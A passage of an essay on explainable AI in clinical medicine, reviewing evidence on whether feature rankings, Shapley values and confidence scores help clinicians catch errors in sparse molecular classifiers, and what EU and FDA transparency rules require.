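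The genuine explanations can also contradict medical knowledge. He and colleagues calculated the influence scores by fitting a simpler formula to the network's outputs, and they added a penalty for scores that did this. In one case, a patient's lunchtime insulin had been halved and their blood sugar had risen. Without the penalty, the explanation counted this combination as a reason for a lower dose, which makes no medical sense. With the penalty, it counted the combination as a reason for a higher dose.

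But the penalty changed only the explanation, not the network. If the network really had responded in the wrong direction, the original explanation would have exposed a dangerous flaw that the corrected one would hide. Experts found the new explanations more correct, as expected, since the researchers had adjusted them to fit expert opinion. This adjustment makes the explanations more pleasant to read but less useful for catching errors.

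### Trust without accuracy

Clinicians often like explanations that confirm what they already believe. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular staff praised charts of Shapley values, and many said the charts fitted their experience. One clinician was pleased to see a familiar blood marker of heart strain at the top. Another admitted not knowing what a Shapley value was. A network can give a familiar marker a high score and still be wrong about the patient.

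Some studies measure little beyond clinicians' reactions to explanations. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists said a report based on Shapley values increased their trust in a heart-rhythm classifier, but they did not diagnose anyone with it. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) measured how 63 doctors changed their decisions about ordering blood before surgery. They accepted the advice more readily when it came with an explanation in clinical language than with Shapley values alone. This is useful to a designer who knows the advice is good, but the same wording could increase the harm if the advice is wrong.

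Clinicians can follow most of a system's predictions even when it performs poorly. In Orlowska's thesis on a tool for deciding whether to admit patients with COVID-19, clinicians followed 86% of the tool's explained predictions, although only half were correct.

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, offer a better measure. It is how often clinicians rely on a model when it is closer to the truth than they are, and don't when it is further away, which they call appropriate reliance. Ten clinicians estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. The model's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations that compared the image with earlier examples reduced the error to 14.3 days and raised appropriate reliance from 65.8% to 69.2%, but neither change was statistically significant. The clinicians'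 confidence rose by a very small but statistically significant amount.

Individual participants differed widely from these averages. With explanations, one participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. None of the characteristics recorded beforehand, such as age and experience, predicted who would benefit. With ten participants, the study could easily have missed a real predictor, but a hospital should not assume that an explanation that helps one doctor will help another.

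### What the reviews count

Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians. Thirteen tested whether explanations changed performance. Five found an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings.

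*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports results that seem more favorable, with better diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies. Most of them compared clinicians before and after they received help, so the gain includes the effect of the prediction itself. For example, in one included study, predictions and heat maps raised the accuracy of neurosurgical diagnosis from 82.5% to 88.5%, but predictions alone had already raised it to 87.7%.

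Other kinds of explanation can help clinicians more. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 101 physicians diagnosed radiology cases, some with a language model's answer and others with its step-by-step reasoning as well. Spitzer (2026) reports that adding the reasoning improved accuracy by 7.2% over the answer alone (p = 0.040). A radiologist can check the claims in a written argument against the image, such as whether a shadow has a sharp edge. A ranking of molecules contains no such argument, so this result doesn't carry over to it.

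Physicians can also improve on bad advice without any explanation. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 critical-care physicians difficult cases on which an AI system often recommended a poor treatment. Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, whereas they would have done so only 31.8% of the time if they had always followed it. They often replaced a poor recommendation with a similar but better treatment, such as a slightly different amount of fluid. Physicians without AI advice chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time, which was not significantly different from the 56.3% with a single recommendation.

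That kind of adjustment suits a dose, which a doctor can raise or lower, but it is less clear what they could adjust about a feature such as "mutation present".

### No trial of a sparse molecular classifier

None of these experiments gave clinicians a sparse network trained on thousands of molecular measurements. The 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review used images or videos, written cases, or heart traces. According to *Clinical XAI*, researchers in genomics usually check explanations with enrichment tests, which look for known biological processes among the highlighted genes. Such tests involve no clinical decisions. The fifth premise is therefore untested for the networks in this field.

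Some of the evidence probably applies to molecular data, including the findings that wrong predictions lower clinicians' accuracy in many settings and that a plausible explanation does not reliably prevent this. The problem may be worse here because a pathologist can't form an independent opinion by reading 7,022 mass-spectrometry signals, as a psychiatrist can about the right drug by reading a patient's history. The pathologist would have to catch the network's errors using other evidence, such as a stain or a scan.

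The confidence score also needs separate testing. Jackson and colleagues found only two studies of systems that displayed their certainty. In one, the display improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the system appeared highly certain. A doctor who sees a score of 0.94 could therefore be less likely to look further in the cases where an error would be hardest to notice.

A trial would not be difficult to design. Pathologists could classify brain tumours with their usual evidence, then with the network's prediction added, and then with the score, list and picture as well. The main obstacle is that a network with 92.8% accuracy would misclassify only about six of the 88 tumours. Researchers would therefore have to show each of those tumours to many pathologists, then use the formula above to weight the results by how often the network is wrong in practice.

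### A wrong prediction that looks right

Suppose a hospital uses a sparse network with five features, trained on the lung data, and it gives a woman's urine sample a score of 0.94 for cancer. She actually has an inflammatory disease, not cancer. In this invented example, the disease raises creatine riboside and N-acetylneuraminic acid, and nobody in the training data had it.

A patient's doctor sees two molecules at the top of the list of features. Both have published links to lung cancer, so the list looks sensible. The list is the same for every patient, so it can't show that anything is unusual about her. The influence scores are specific to her, and they correctly attribute the prediction to her high levels of the two molecules. A repeat measurement would confirm that the levels are high.

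In the picture, the patient's dot lies in the middle of the cancer cluster. The confidence score is calculated from the same two coordinates, so it supports the same prediction. The doctor seems to have four reasons to believe the prediction, but all of them come from the same two high readings. Good calibration in the original study would not help, because the patient is unlike the people in that study.

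A doctor who knew that the patient's disease raises both molecules could use the list to discount the prediction. This is an advantage of a short list of identified molecules, but the doctor needs knowledge that the display doesn't supply. A doctor couldn't do this with an unidentified signal such as M344T54.

The network's reconstruction step could provide a warning. If the woman's disease alters hundreds of other signals, the network will probably reconstruct her sample worse than usual, and software could alert the doctor whenever the reconstruction error exceeds that of 99% of held-out people. The network reconstructs every sample poorly because it uses only two numbers, so the check would catch only large abnormalities. The laboratory would also have to measure all 2,944 signals. If the hospital had used the short list to develop a cheap five-molecule test, it would no longer have the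 measurements needed for the check.

A plain description of the people in the training data would be simpler than an explanation of the score. If it showed that the study included nobody with inflammatory disease, a doctor treating someone with such a disease would know not to rely on the score. Testing the network on patients with other illnesses before using it would be even better, because it would show how often the network gives false alarms for them.

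### Validation or reasons

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that current methods for explaining individual predictions cannot do what people expect of them. Nicolson and colleagues report that such critics prefer "rigorous internal and external validation", which means testing the model thoroughly on patients from the original setting and from elsewhere. Similarly, doctors already prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work.

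Validation only establishes how often a system is wrong, while a doctor needs to know whether it is wrong about a particular patient. An explanation can help with that only if the doctor can judge whether it makes sense. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, many clinicians evidently failed to do so even when the heat map highlighted the wrong part of the X-ray. The woman with inflammatory disease is a harder case because the explanation highlights the right molecules.

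Defenders of explanations also argue that doctors owe patients reasons. A patient about to have part of a lung removed can fairly ask why, and the network's 81% accuracy is a poor answer. So is an influence score, because the feature may be a suppressor or a trace of smoking. The doctor's reasons should come from medical evidence, such as a biopsy, with the network's result and error rate as one part of the case.

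A better reason to show the inputs is that it helps people contest a result. A patient who knows that a prediction depended on five blood values can ask whether the laboratory mixed up the samples, and a doctor can repeat the measurement. A short list is clearly better for this than thousands of signals. A readable rule would be even better, because the patient could work out whether a corrected value would have changed the result.

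The experiments favour validation over explanations for catching errors and deciding how far to rely on a system. They provide almost no evidence on whether explanations help clinicians talk with patients or choose further tests, so the case for explanations in those tasks is based mainly on argument.

### What regulators ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe each system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, override it, and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties. According to The National Law Review, they now begin on 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.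 The later date is meant for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

None of this requires a ranking of features for each patient. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain individual decisions, but only for listed uses, which include emergency triage but not diagnostic devices in general. European data-protection law also gives a right to meaningful information about the logic of a fully automated decision. That right often won't apply in a clinic, because a doctor formally makes the decision.

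Malcom and Smith report that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has called on developers to make a model's logic transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review it. In 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and the British medicines regulator published joint principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. The regulators ask developers to communicate a device's intended use, development and performance, and its logic when available.

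A list of five molecules would meet a small part of these demands. It identifies the inputs, which is more than many networks provide, but a clinician cannot review a network's reasoning from their names. The list also leaves out who the training patients were, how accurate the system is for different groups, and when not to use it. The woman's doctor would have needed that information, and developers can supply it for any network, sparse or not.
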